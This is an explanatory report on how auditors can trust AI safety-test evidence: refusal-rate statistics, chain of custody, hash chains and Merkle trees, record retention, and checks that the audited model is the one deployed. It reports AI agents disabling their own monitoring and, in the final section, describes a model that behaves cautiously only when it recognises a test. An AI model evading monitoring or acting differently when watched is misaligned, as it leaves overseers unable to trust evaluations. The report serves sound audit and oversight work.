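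The manifest shows two versions of the scores. In E4a, the grading program counted one failure, an answer that began with an apology and then explained part of the process. Four days later, the evaluation team rescored it as a refusal. If that answer counts as a failure, the observed refusal rate is still 99.97% over 3,000 answers, but the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 0.16% and the claim no longer has enough support. An examiner with E3 and the scoring rule can read the answer and decide how it should be scored, but one with only E4b would not know that its score had changed.

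The developer's earlier test also fails to meet the standard, even without the 25 failures that someone removed. The remaining 5 failures in 9,975 requests give an upper bound of about 0.105%, slightly above the limit.

A test that allows no failures can also reject good systems. An assistant that fails once in 2,000 requests on average would pass a 3,000-request test that allows no failures only about 22% of the time. It would pass a 20,000-request test that allows 12 failures about 79% of the time. The developer should set the test size and pass mark in the sampling plan before the test begins.

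### What breaks the figure

The bound can be wrong even when the arithmetic is right, because the rule of three assumes independent trials. The 3,000 requests might consist of 100 ideas in 30 wordings each. If the assistant treats all wordings of an idea alike, the test contains only 100 independent trials and the bound is about 3%, thirty times the claimed bound. The effective number of independent trials is usually somewhere between 100 and 3,000. A test without failures can't show where, because every answer has the same score, so the examiner has to judge from the requests in E2 and the sampling plan.

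A test can also mislead if its requests are unrepresentative. Suppose that 90% of real requests about nerve agents are blunt and 10% are disguised as fiction or schoolwork, but the test used only blunt ones. If the assistant never fails on blunt requests but fails on 2% of disguised ones, its overall failure rate is 0.2%, twice the claimed limit. Testing more blunt requests would not reveal this. The sampling plan should explain where the requests came from, and the examiner should compare them with a sample of real ones if privacy rules permit.

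A faulty grading program can miss harmful answers and make the system look safer than it is. To check for this, the examiner can run the grader on the 50 harmful answers in the file of known failures and count how many it flags. If it flags 30, it catches about 60% of failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 0.17%. The developer would need 5,000 requests without a flagged failure to bring the bound back to 0.1%. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of the grader's quality, and new failures may be harder to detect than old ones. Reading a few of the 3,000 answers by hand is a weaker check. If there are two failures among them, a random sample of 300 has only about a 19% chance of including at least one.

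Discarded runs are harder to detect. A system that fails an average of once in a thousand requests has about a 5% chance of a clean run, meaning no failures, over 3,000 requests. A team that repeats the test 14 times with fresh requests has a better than even chance of at least one clean run, and could report only that run. The list of runs in E6 should expose this if the server created it automatically and nobody edited it, but one file isn't enough to determine more broadly whether a developer has left out evidence.

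Repeated runs can be legitimate, as when a developer finds a failure, repairs the assistant and tests it again. But the earlier result then applies to the earlier version, and the requests that guided the repair are no longer a fair test of the repaired one. The binder should include both runs, and the second should use new requests.

### Does a binder reward paperwork?

A common objection to documentation rules is that a company can become good at producing documents without making anything safer. The worst example is the British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a safety case, completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the dangers that led to the fire, and that the people who worked on it had assumed all along that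 the aircraft was safe.

Insurers have made a milder version of the complaint. In one of the comment letters NAIC collected, a trade group called Exhibit D "an overly burdensome manual process" and asked the regulators to drop it. Staff who fill in forms about data sources have less time to test models, and the people who know a model best often have to fill in the forms.

The objection is strongest against regimes that ask for descriptions. A questionnaire that asks insurers to discuss their human oversight will mostly get well-written descriptions rather than evidence of it. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, told the NAIC working group in August that two companies can have the same policy and very different governance in practice. He called a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change "weak evidence", and wanted companies to show a case where a person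 had challenged an AI system's result, changed it or stopped the process.

Requiring raw records makes it harder for a developer to fill the binder with good prose. A properly conducted test already produces most of these records, so the developer mainly needs to index the requests, answers, scores and run list. If it cannot produce them, the examiner has reason to doubt the 99.9% figure. The examiner should also give no credit for length, because seven files that let somebody recompute the result are more useful than hundreds of pages about the developer's commitment to safety.

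Haddon-Cave's findings also support including a separate list of gaps. BAE Systems, which prepared the Nimrod safety case, had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and did not make this clear to its customer. A page at the front listing these hazards would have made it difficult to approve the safety case without noticing them.

The reply is less convincing about known failures. A developer that searches hard for failures will list more of them than one that barely looks, so a careless reader may prefer the developer that barely looked. Examiners can partly correct for this by asking how many people searched, for how long and with what methods, since an empty list means very little if one engineer spent two days on it.

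## Chain of custody

A chain of custody is the record of who collected, held, moved, copied or changed an item of evidence, and when. A binder's manifest lists each item with its date and hash, but an examiner also needs to know what happened to the item before it reached the binder. If the file of 3,000 answers from the refusal test spent four days on an engineer's laptop, and the developer cannot say who opened it during that time, a sceptical regulator will trust the file less, even if it is sound.

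### Forensic standards and court rules

Chain of custody comes from criminal investigation, where the police have to show that the powder tested in the laboratory is the powder taken from the suspect's car. *Chain Of Custody*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute NIST, defines the term as a "chronological record of the transfer, handling and storage of an item" from collection to final return or disposal.

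The main international standard for digital evidence is ISO/IEC 27037, *Guidelines for identification, collection, acquisition, and preservation of digital evidence* (2012). It distinguishes collection (gathering physical objects such as laptops) from acquisition (copying a defined set of data). AI examiners mostly do the second, because removing a developer's servers is rarely practical. The standard defines a digital evidence copy as the data together with a means of verifying it, which in practice is usually a hash.

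ISO/IEC 27037 is for investigators who arrive after an incident. It leaves out "forensic readiness", the work an organisation does in advance so that good evidence will exist if somebody needs it. An AI test is easier to prepare for, because the developer knows when it will start and can have the recording equipment running.

In an American federal court, a party that offers a record must give enough evidence to support a finding that the record is what the party claims. For most digital records this used to require a witness, but since December 2017 a written certificate from a qualified person can be enough. Rule 902(13) of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* covers records from an electronic system that "produces an accurate result", and Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device or file, which experts usually verify by comparing hashes. JD Supra's *Strategic Implications of Amendments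 to the Federal Rules of Evidence* notes that the changes concern only authenticity, so an opponent can still argue that an authentic record is irrelevant or wrong. A gap in custody does not usually keep evidence out of court, but the other side can use it to challenge the evidence.

Developers already keep several things that resemble a chain of custody. Data provenance describes where data came from, such as the websites that supplied a training set, and how people or programs transformed it. An audit log automatically records events on one system, so it might show that an engineer downloaded the answers to a laptop but not what happened to them there. A backup is a spare copy for restoring lost data. Comparing it with the current file can reveal a change, but not who made it.

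### The custody record

A custody record for an AI test needs about nine fields.

| Field | What to record | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Identifier and short description | Two files are both called "results_final" |
| Hash | The value and the name of the hash function | Nobody can tell whether the file has changed |
| Source system | Machine, model version, system prompt and filter settings | The answers may come from a different model |
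| Method and time of capture | Recording program, its version and its clock | A partial export passes for the whole file |
| Collector | The person or program, and who was responsible for it | Nobody can answer questions about the capture |
| Transfers | Sender, recipient, time, and the hash at each end | Each side blames the other for a change |
| Derived copies | What changed, who changed it, and the original's hash | A reformatted copy looks like tampering |
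| Storage | Location, and who can open or alter the item | Anyone in the company could have edited it |
| Disposal | Date, method and who approved it | A routine deletion looks like concealment |

CEN's *Digital Chain of Custody for CBRNE Evidence* (2024), a European specification for evidence from chemical, nuclear and similar incidents, has a comparable list of details to record: who holds an item, when and where each transfer happens, and the item's status at that point.

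Derived copies are the easiest to forget. If an engineer opens the answers in a spreadsheet and saves them, the program may reformat the dates, and then the hash will no longer match. An auditor who finds this mismatch with no explanation may spend days investigating it.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short value. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits, and changing a single comma in the file produces an unrelated value. To replace a file with a different one that has the same hash, a forger would have to try about 2²⁵⁶ files. A developer that prepares two versions in advance needs only about 2¹²⁸ attempts, because any matching pair will do. At a billion billion attempts a second, this would still take about ten trillion years.

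Researchers have made pairs of different files with the same hash under the older, weaker functions MD5 and SHA-1, so a hash is hard to assess if the record does not name the function.

Separate hashes protect each file but not the list of files, since somebody can delete a file and its hash together. A hash chain protects the sequence as well. Write H for the hash function, r₁, r₂ and r₃ for three records, and ‖ for joining two pieces of data end to end. The links of the chain are then:

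- h₁ = H(r₁)
- h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂)
- h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃)

Each new link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new record, so h₃ depends on all three records.

SHA-256 is tedious to compute by hand, but a toy function works in the same way. Each new link is the remainder after multiplying the previous link by 7, adding the new record and dividing by 101. Suppose the records are the lengths of three answers: 12, 45 and 30 words. Somebody then cuts an awkward sentence from the second answer, leaving 38 words.

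| Record | Original length | Original link | Length after the edit | Link after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 7 × 12 + 45 = 129, remainder 28 | 38 | 7 × 12 + 38 = 122, remainder 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 7 × 28 + 30 = 226, remainder 24 | 30 | 7 × 21 + 30 = 177, remainder 76 |

The third answer is the same as before, but its link has changed from 24 to 76. An examiner who recomputes the links and compares them with the stored ones will find the first mismatch at record 2, where the edit happened. The toy function is easy to defeat, because padding the third answer to 79 words would bring the last link back to 24. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find a record that compensates for an edit.

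A hash chain also reveals when somebody has inserted, moved or deleted a record in the middle. But a person who controls the whole file can edit record 2 and recompute the second and third links, and the chain will still be consistent. They can also delete records from the end without changing any earlier link. Only somebody who had kept the original last link, 24, would notice either change.

### Merkle trees

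To check the first record in a chain of a million against the last link, an examiner needs all the others, and the developer may not want to hand them over. A Merkle tree avoids this problem.

Take four records and hash each one to get a, b, c and d. Then hash them in pairs to get H(a ‖ b) and H(c ‖ d), and hash those two values together to get a single value called the root. To prove that the third record belongs to the tree, the developer gives the examiner that record, d and H(a ‖ b). The examiner takes four steps:

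1. Hash the record to get c.
2. Join c to d and hash the result to get H(c ‖ d).
3. Join H(a ‖ b) to H(c ‖ d) and hash again.
4. Compare the result with the root.

The proof needed two hashes for four records. Each further hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold, so a proof with n hashes is enough for 2ⁿ records. Twenty hashes of 32 bytes each take up 640 bytes and are enough for 1,048,576 records. The proof for any one of the 3,000 answers in the refusal test needs at most 12 hashes.

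The examiner does not see the other records, but their hashes can still reveal some of their contents. If an answer was only "I can't help with that", anyone can hash those words and look for a match. The recording program should therefore add a long random value to each record before hashing it.

Public logs of the certificates that identify websites already use this method, with Merkle trees that have billions of entries. They also provide a separate proof that today's log contains everything in yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order.

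### Signatures, timestamps and an outside copy

Hashes reveal changes but do not identify who made a record. A digital signature identifies the signer through a pair of keys. The signer uses a private key to produce the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the recording program signs every link, an engineer without the private key cannot insert a forged record undetected, and the developer cannot easily deny that the record is its own. But whoever holds the private key can still sign a false record or replace an old one.

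A trusted timestamp prevents backdating. The developer sends a hash of the record to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the result without seeing the record itself. A developer that rewrites a record in December cannot get a November timestamp for the new version. However, a timestamp proves only that a record existed by a certain time. A dishonest developer could obtain timestamps for several versions on the same day and later show only the most flattering one.

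Rewriting or shortening the chain unnoticed is much harder if an outsider, such as the auditor or a regulator, holds a copy of the latest link or root, because the altered chain must match the value the developer has already sent. The value reveals practically nothing about the records. Protection begins when the outsider receives it, so a developer that sends one value a day can still rewrite up to a day's records. For a two-hour test, sending one every few minutes would be better.

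Signatures may also fail before the records expire. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the newer American post-quantum standards were unaffected. A developer that must keep records for ten years should use those standards, and sign and timestamp old records again before an older method becomes unsafe.

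OpenAI reported in October 2026 that AI agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The system under examination must therefore have no access to the recording program or its keys.

### One answer from capture to report

Suppose answer 1,742 was the one that explained part of the process for making a nerve agent and that the evaluation team rescored as a refusal. A good custody log for it might look like this:

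| Date | Event | Responsible | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 November, 14:52 | A separate machine records the request and answer | Recording program | Signed link 1,742, with model version and settings |
| 5 November, 16:10 | The test ends, and the root goes to a timestamp service and the auditor | Recording program | The root and its timestamp |
| 5 November, 18:00 | The answer scores as a failure | Grading program | First score |
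| 9 November | The answer becomes a refusal | A named reviewer | Second score, with the reviewer's reason |
| 16 November | The auditor receives all 3,000 answers and recomputes the root | Auditor | A match with the root from 5 November |
| 20 November | The auditor makes an extract without the chemistry | Auditor | The extract's hash and the original's |
| 1 December | The regulator receives the audit report, the extract and 12 hashes | Regulator's records officer | Receipt |
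| 10 December | An inspector reads the original at the developer's office and recomputes the root | Regulator | A second match |

The regulator can state in its own report that the answer is the one the test produced on 5 November, four days before anyone rescored it. The developer cannot plausibly say that the auditor doctored the answer, because the auditor would have had to do so before the root existed. The only remaining disagreement is whether the answer counts as a refusal, and people can settle that by reading it. Without a log like this, the parties may have to argue by letter about what went missing, as OpenAI and the newspapers did after the erasure in 2024.

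Removing the chemistry to make the extract changes the hash, so the regulator has to trust the auditor's extract until the inspector sees the original. The recording program can avoid this by hashing each paragraph separately and building the tree from those hashes. The auditor can then show the harmless paragraphs in full and give only the hashes of the others.

### What custody cannot show

A perfect chain of custody does not show that a record was true when the program captured it. The test server may have had the wrong model version in its settings or a clock that was an hour slow. If somebody altered a transcript before the first hash, the chain protects the altered version. Recording the answers as the assistant produces them, rather than when staff export them a week later, therefore helps. An examiner should still compare some records with another source, such as the bill for the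 computing time.

A chain of custody also cannot show that the evidence is complete. Numbered records reveal when a record is missing from the chain, but they don't reveal tests run on another server. The developer could run the refusal test 14 times, keep an accurate chain of custody for each run, and give the auditor only one of them.

Cryptography can make these limits harder to see. A report with timestamps and a Merkle root looks more rigorous than one with a spreadsheet, even if the same engineer chose the same favourable run for both.

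### How long developers must keep records

Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, developers will have to keep a system's technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. They will have to keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Organisations that use the system will have the same minimum for the logs they control.

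Three years after release, an examiner should still find the signed test reports, but the logs that show whether a filter was on for real users may be gone. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies to high-risk systems, and a general chatbot is not usually one. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models promise to keep documentation for ten years after release, but it does not have to include logs from the live product. An examiner who will need those logs should ask for them early.

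American securities law is stricter about the form of records. Rule 17a-4 requires brokers to keep many of their business records for three or six years. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains that firms used to have to keep electronic records in a write-once format, which nobody can overwrite or erase. Since 2023, they have been able to use a system with a complete, time-stamped audit trail instead. The trail must show every change and deletion, when it was made and, where applicable, who made it, and it must allow the firm to recreate the original. If an examiner asks, the firm must produce both the record and its trail in a reasonably usable electronic format.

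Write-once storage prevents changes to records, while an audit trail only reveals them, and it is reliable only if administrators cannot edit it. But an audit trail lets firms use their ordinary business systems, which makes it the more realistic model for an AI developer. The developer can remove much of the doubt about whether someone has edited the trail by sending its latest hash to an outside party.

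The securities rule exempts drafts. WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) notes that the trail covers only the final records that brokers must keep. For example, a broker's daily list of trades needs a trail, but earlier versions from the same day do not. National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* similarly lets American government agencies destroy some "intermediary" records as soon as the next version exists. Under either kind of rule, the refusal developer could call the first set of scores, with its one failure, a draft and delete it. A retention rule for AI tests should cover every score that a person or program assigned.

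On 3 December 2026, a US Department of Justice memo told prosecutors to consider whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of what its staff and its AI systems did (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). They should also consider whether it was reasonable for the company to choose zero data retention, under which the AI provider generally does not store prompts or outputs. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, stresses that the memo creates no new duties and requires no particular recordkeeping procedure. A company can still choose to keep very few records, but it may have to defend that choice to a prosecutor if something goes wrong.

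### Orders to preserve evidence

Courts and regulators can also order a company to keep records it would normally delete. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI, in the newspapers' copyright case, to preserve all ChatGPT output logs it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally removed deleted and temporary chats within 30 days. The newspapers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were especially likely to delete their conversations. The order covered the free and paid consumer versions, but not the enterprise version or business customers with zero-retention agreements.

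The loss of privacy mostly affected people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Someone who had deleted a conversation about an illness or a divorce could reasonably expect it to disappear, but OpenAI now had to keep it indefinitely. OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users. It stored the data separately and let only a small legal and security team access it. Its duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those already saved under the order.

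The order was probably broader than it needed to be. The newspapers had suspicions about how often deleted conversations contained their articles, and a random sample could have tested those. If one deleted conversation in a thousand reproduced an article, a sample of 100,000 would contain about a hundred examples. However, a sample loses most of the individual cases, which a court might need to calculate damages. An examiner checking a refusal rate doesn't need every case and can ask for a sample.

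A developer can delete conversations without destroying the custody record if it builds the chain from hashes of the conversations instead of the conversations themselves. It keeps the hashes when it deletes the text, so the chain still verifies, and the disposal field records what the developer deleted, when, and on whose authority.

In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, to undress people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that this produced at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children. On 8 January 2026, the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year, and it opened a formal investigation later that month. The order mainly covered the company's own records, so it probably intruded less on users'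 privacy than the ChatGPT order, though data about Grok could well include people's prompts and pictures.

Retention orders of this kind leave the evidence with the company under investigation. A regulator can reduce the risk of tampering by asking for a list of the files and their hashes on the day the order takes effect. This takes the company little work and reveals very little about the contents. When inspectors arrive, they can use the list to identify any file that has changed or disappeared and ask about it.

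## Whether the model examined is the model in use

The identity problem is the difficulty of showing that the system an examiner tested is the one people use. Well-kept evidence doesn't solve it. Suppose an auditor holds all 3,000 answers from the refusal test, with a hash and a custody record for each, and the answers came from the version on the test server on 5 November. If the developer moved its customers to a cheaper version on 20 November, nothing in the binder would show the change.

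An audit of one version is weak evidence about another, even if both have the same name. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that companies often offer a model under a fixed version name but may change the software and hardware that run it. They may also alter the model itself, for example to block a new way around its safeguards. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, add that a provider may send some requests to a different model when its service is busy, and that a dishonest provider may substitute a smaller model to save money.

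### What has to match

Seven parts of a system can change without any change in the product's name.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Brief further training on customer-service chats | The model becomes too eager to help |
| Numerical precision | 4 bits for each weight instead of 16 | Borderline answers shift |
| System prompt | Someone deletes a sentence about dangerous chemistry | The assistant answers more questions |
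| Filters | A higher threshold for blocking an answer | More harmful answers get through |
| Tools | The assistant gains web search | It can find instructions it never learned |
| Routing | Short requests go to a smaller model | Some users get a model nobody tested |
| Sampling settings | More randomness in the choice of words | Rare failures become more common |

Quantisation, a reduction in a model's numerical precision, makes the model cheaper to run. It usually changes the model's behaviour only slightly, so it is hard to detect.

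A sensible rule is to reopen an audit when a change to the product could plausibly push the result past the limit in the claim, since an audit reopened by every change would never end. The 3,000-request test only just supports its 0.1% limit, so a change to any of the seven parts is a reason to repeat it. If the developer had sent 30,000 requests without a failure, the upper bound would be about 0.01%, and a short check might be enough after a minor change. Small changes add up, so the developer should compare each new version with the one the auditor examined rather than with the previous version.

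### Huawei's source code

British officials spent about a decade on an older form of this problem. In November 2010, the Chinese telecoms company Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an arrangement with the government. Its security-cleared staff examined the source code of equipment for British networks. But the equipment runs binaries, the files that a build process makes from source code. If the binaries came from different code, the staff could learn little about the networks from the code they examined.

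Under the proposed solution, called binary equivalence, HCSEC would itself build a product from the source code and check that the result was equivalent to the version Huawei had built in China. The first attempt, in 2011, failed because Huawei's head office had been sending only part of the code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020). Huawei appears to have supplied the full code since 2017.

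The centre had the full code and completed 39 product evaluations in 2018, but the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019), which supervised it, could not be confident that the code the centre had examined was the code used to build the binaries in British networks. The board found that Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, that some build tools could turn the same code into different binaries, and that components that seemed to have the same version number differed significantly.

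By the end of 2019, HCSEC had verified eight builds, though each still took special effort. That year, Britain's four network operators were using five versions of one 5G base station. Huawei claimed that the versions belonged to a single product line, but its patches were so large that HCSEC had to analyse different code for each operator. An AI developer could similarly keep a model's name through a series of large updates.

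Eight builds also met the government's expectations in 2020, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021), but the centre's work showed no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. A proven link between source and binary means only that what examiners learn from the code applies to the product. The board had warned in 2019 that such a link gives no assurance of quality or security.

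AI developers have one advantage over Huawei because weights need no compiling and a hash can identify them exactly. But the hash of a file in storage does not show which file the live service loaded, or whether the service quantised the weights afterwards.

### The Llama 4 leaderboard entry

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick. An entry under that name reached second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on pairs of answers, but the entry was not the model Meta had released. Meta's announcement had credited the score to "an experimental chat version". The software developer Willison missed that phrase when he reported the ranking in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, and then added a correction.

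LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena also changed its own policies. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the released version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and quotes a social media post that put it in 32nd place.

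Meta had disclosed the difference, but not where people reading the leaderboard would see it. LMArena could check the difference by testing the released version, because Meta had published the weights. When a developer keeps its weights private, outsiders have to rely on the model's answers.

### Comparing answers from outside

Two copies of the same model can give different answers because language models choose words partly at random. They can differ even with the randomness switched off, because computers round numbers and the order of addition therefore affects the result. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that such differences occasionally change one token (a word or part of a word), and the rest of the answer then diverges. When Cai and colleagues compared several commercial services with their own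 copies of two small models, the answers to 100 requests never matched exactly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compared whole collections of answers. The examiner sends the same prompts many times to a trusted reference copy and to the live service. The similarity of two answers to a prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The examiner then calculates:

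difference = average similarity within the reference answers + average similarity within the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the three averages are about equal and the difference is close to zero. If two answers from the same set match in 12 positions on average, but two answers from different sets match in only 9, the difference is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. To find out whether chance could explain this, the examiner shuffles the answers between the sets many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference of 6 or more, the test flags the service.

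With 25 prompts and an average of 10 answers to each, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a model that had been quantised or watermarked (altered so that its text carries a hidden statistical signature). It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. It always detected a completely different model, except within the Llama family, where the chance was about 75% for some pairs.

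In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models and flagged 11, for less than $1 per audit. A flag doesn't prove dishonesty, since a company may have implemented a setting incorrectly.

Cai and colleagues found ways for a dishonest provider to pass the test. The test had less than a 20% chance of detecting 8-bit quantisation in the smaller model they tried. For a larger model, they mixed answers from a quantised copy with genuine ones. When 20% of the answers came from the copy, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags an honest service. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

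Substituting another model for even some requests can easily make a claim about a rare failure false. Suppose the genuine assistant fails on 0.05% of dangerous requests and a cheaper substitute fails on 1%. If the substitute handles 20% of requests, the overall failure rate is 80% × 0.05% + 20% × 1% = 0.24%, more than twice the claimed limit. A substitute this much worse would probably be easier to detect than a quantised copy, but an examiner could not count on detecting it.

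### Newer tests for substitution

Some later methods are much more sensitive but need better access. In *DiFR* (2025), the examiner replays the service's answers on a trusted copy of the model, using the same random seed, which determines the model's random choices. Nearly every token should then match. The method distinguished 4-bit quantisation from honest service almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999, from only 300 tokens of output. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) also needs an authentic copy, but avoids query patterns that a provider could recognise. For a closed model, the developer would have to give a copy to the examiner or somebody the examiner trusts.

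The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* compares the probabilities a model assigns to words and can detect a single step of fine-tuning. But only 23% of the services its researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, returned those probabilities. The method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets comparable results from text alone, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next cheapest text-only method. It first searches for prompts on which the model is nearly undecided between two outputs, because even a small change to the model can switch which one it produces.

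*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler idea. A language model asked to pick a random number tends to pick some numbers more often than others, and the favoured numbers differ from model to model. The researchers asked five questions of this kind 50 times each and compared the counts with 1,000 stored answers per question from the genuine model. They tried all 240 ways of substituting one of 16 models for another. For the four advertised models they studied most closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct, and an audit cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents.

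The test can also flag a service that runs the right model with different settings. A customer who only wants to know which model is running would consider this a false alarm, but an auditor might find it useful, because a new system prompt can invalidate a claim about refusals just as a new model can. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish changed settings from partial substitution, where a different model answers some of the requests. Changed settings shift the whole set of answers a little, while partial substitution adds a few answers that the genuine model would hardly ever give.

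Passing Gao and colleagues' test is weaker evidence than failing it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of AI models, warns that a pass does not prove that a reseller supplies the model it advertises, because the test covers only the samples the examiner collected.

These tests are easy to repeat after an audit. The auditor of the refusal assistant could record its answers to a few hundred harmless prompts during the examination, then send the same prompts every month from ordinary customer accounts. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, an honest developer would have about a 46% chance of being flagged at least once in a year. The auditor should therefore repeat a failed test, and then ask the developer what changed, before accusing them of substitution.

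### Proofs from inside

Outside tests can show that substitution is unlikely, but hardware can give more direct evidence if the developer cooperates. A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs a program in encrypted memory. It is designed so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter the program while it runs, which also makes it useful for protecting secrets.

When an enclave starts, the chip hashes the firmware and software it loads and signs the hashes with a key meant never to leave the chip. The signed hashes are called an attestation. An examiner checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hashes with those of the approved software. The software in the enclave can also hash a model's weights and have the chip sign that hash.

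Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, combine these parts in three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too large, an enclave makes a quantised version and publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the two versions.
2. **Audit.** The developer sends the encrypted model to an enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test program and questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes the result with an attestation that names the model, program and questions by their hashes.
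3. **Use.** A customer sends a prompt to another enclave, which first checks that its model has the hash in the published attestations. The answer comes with an attestation that links the model, prompt, answer and audit result.

An attestation made during the audit shows only which model ran that day. Each later answer also comes with an attestation, so a customer or regulator can check at any time whether that answer came from the audited model.

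The prototype was slow, mainly because it ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for AI. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second and $0.12 on a GPU without an enclave. At those speeds, 3,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly four days instead of 50 minutes. Newer GPUs have their own secure mode. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model in this mode and lost less than 3% of the GPU's capacity when it handled 64 requests at once. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that the mode did not yet work across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

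The preparation step can mean that the model examined is again not the model in use. An attestation can prove that an enclave made the small model from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the quantised model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, while the version on the GPU answered 58.9%, partly because of its higher precision. An audit of one would therefore be at best a rough guide to the other.

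Attestation also depends on the hardware manufacturer, which could make a mistake or misuse its keys. Researchers have found ways to learn an enclave's secrets from side effects of its computation, and ways to interfere with the computation itself. The attestation identifies the software version, so a user can reject versions with known flaws. Running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware makes a false result less likely, but creates more places where the developer's and auditor's secrets could leak.

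An attestation covers only what is in the enclave. If the output filter runs on a separate server, the developer can relax it without changing the signed hashes. To support the refusal claim, the enclave would need to contain the system prompt, filters and routing rules as well as the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A developer could use one to show that a particular model, whose weights it committed to in advance, produces a given answer to a given prompt. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the developer's hardware.

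These proofs take a long time to compute. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image-recognition model with 68 million parameters. A language model makes a new prediction for every token, so at 41 minutes each, proofs for 3,000 answers of 200 tokens would take about 47 years on one machine. A modern language model is also far larger than that image model.

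*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reduces the work by proving only a sample of the steps, and covers models of up to 70 billion parameters. The developer first commits to the whole calculation, so it cannot adjust a step after learning which ones it must prove. Sampling should work well against a developer that ran a different model throughout, because most of the steps would be wrong. A single false step is much easier to miss. If the examiner checks eight of 80 steps at random, there is a 90% chance of missing it.

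The proofs in *Seal, Then Sample* cover only a reference version of the model, which has quantised weights and always picks the most likely token. An ordinary service with different rounding and some randomness may answer differently. A developer could also run the reference version later, so the proof is not evidence of what the live service ran earlier. Someone also has to check that the mathematical description in the proof matches the intended model.

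### A model that recognises the examination

The refusal assistant could still behave differently when a request looks like a test, even if it runs in an enclave with its filters and system prompt, each answer has a valid attestation, and every hash matches the audited version. It could do this without being aware of the test, because training may have linked certain features of test requests with cautious answers.

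Suppose the assistant recognises 95% of the auditor's requests as tests and refuses them all, but fails on 1% of the rest. Its failure rate in the audit is 5% × 1%, or 0.05%, which satisfies the claim. If it mistakes 5% of real dangerous requests for tests, its failure rate in use is 95% × 1%, or 0.95%, nineteen times as high.

No identity check would find anything wrong, because the same weights produce the cautious answers in the audit and, given different requests, the harmful ones in the live service. The enclave would correctly attest to both. An outside comparison would also pass, since it sends the same prompts to both systems and would get the same kinds of answers.

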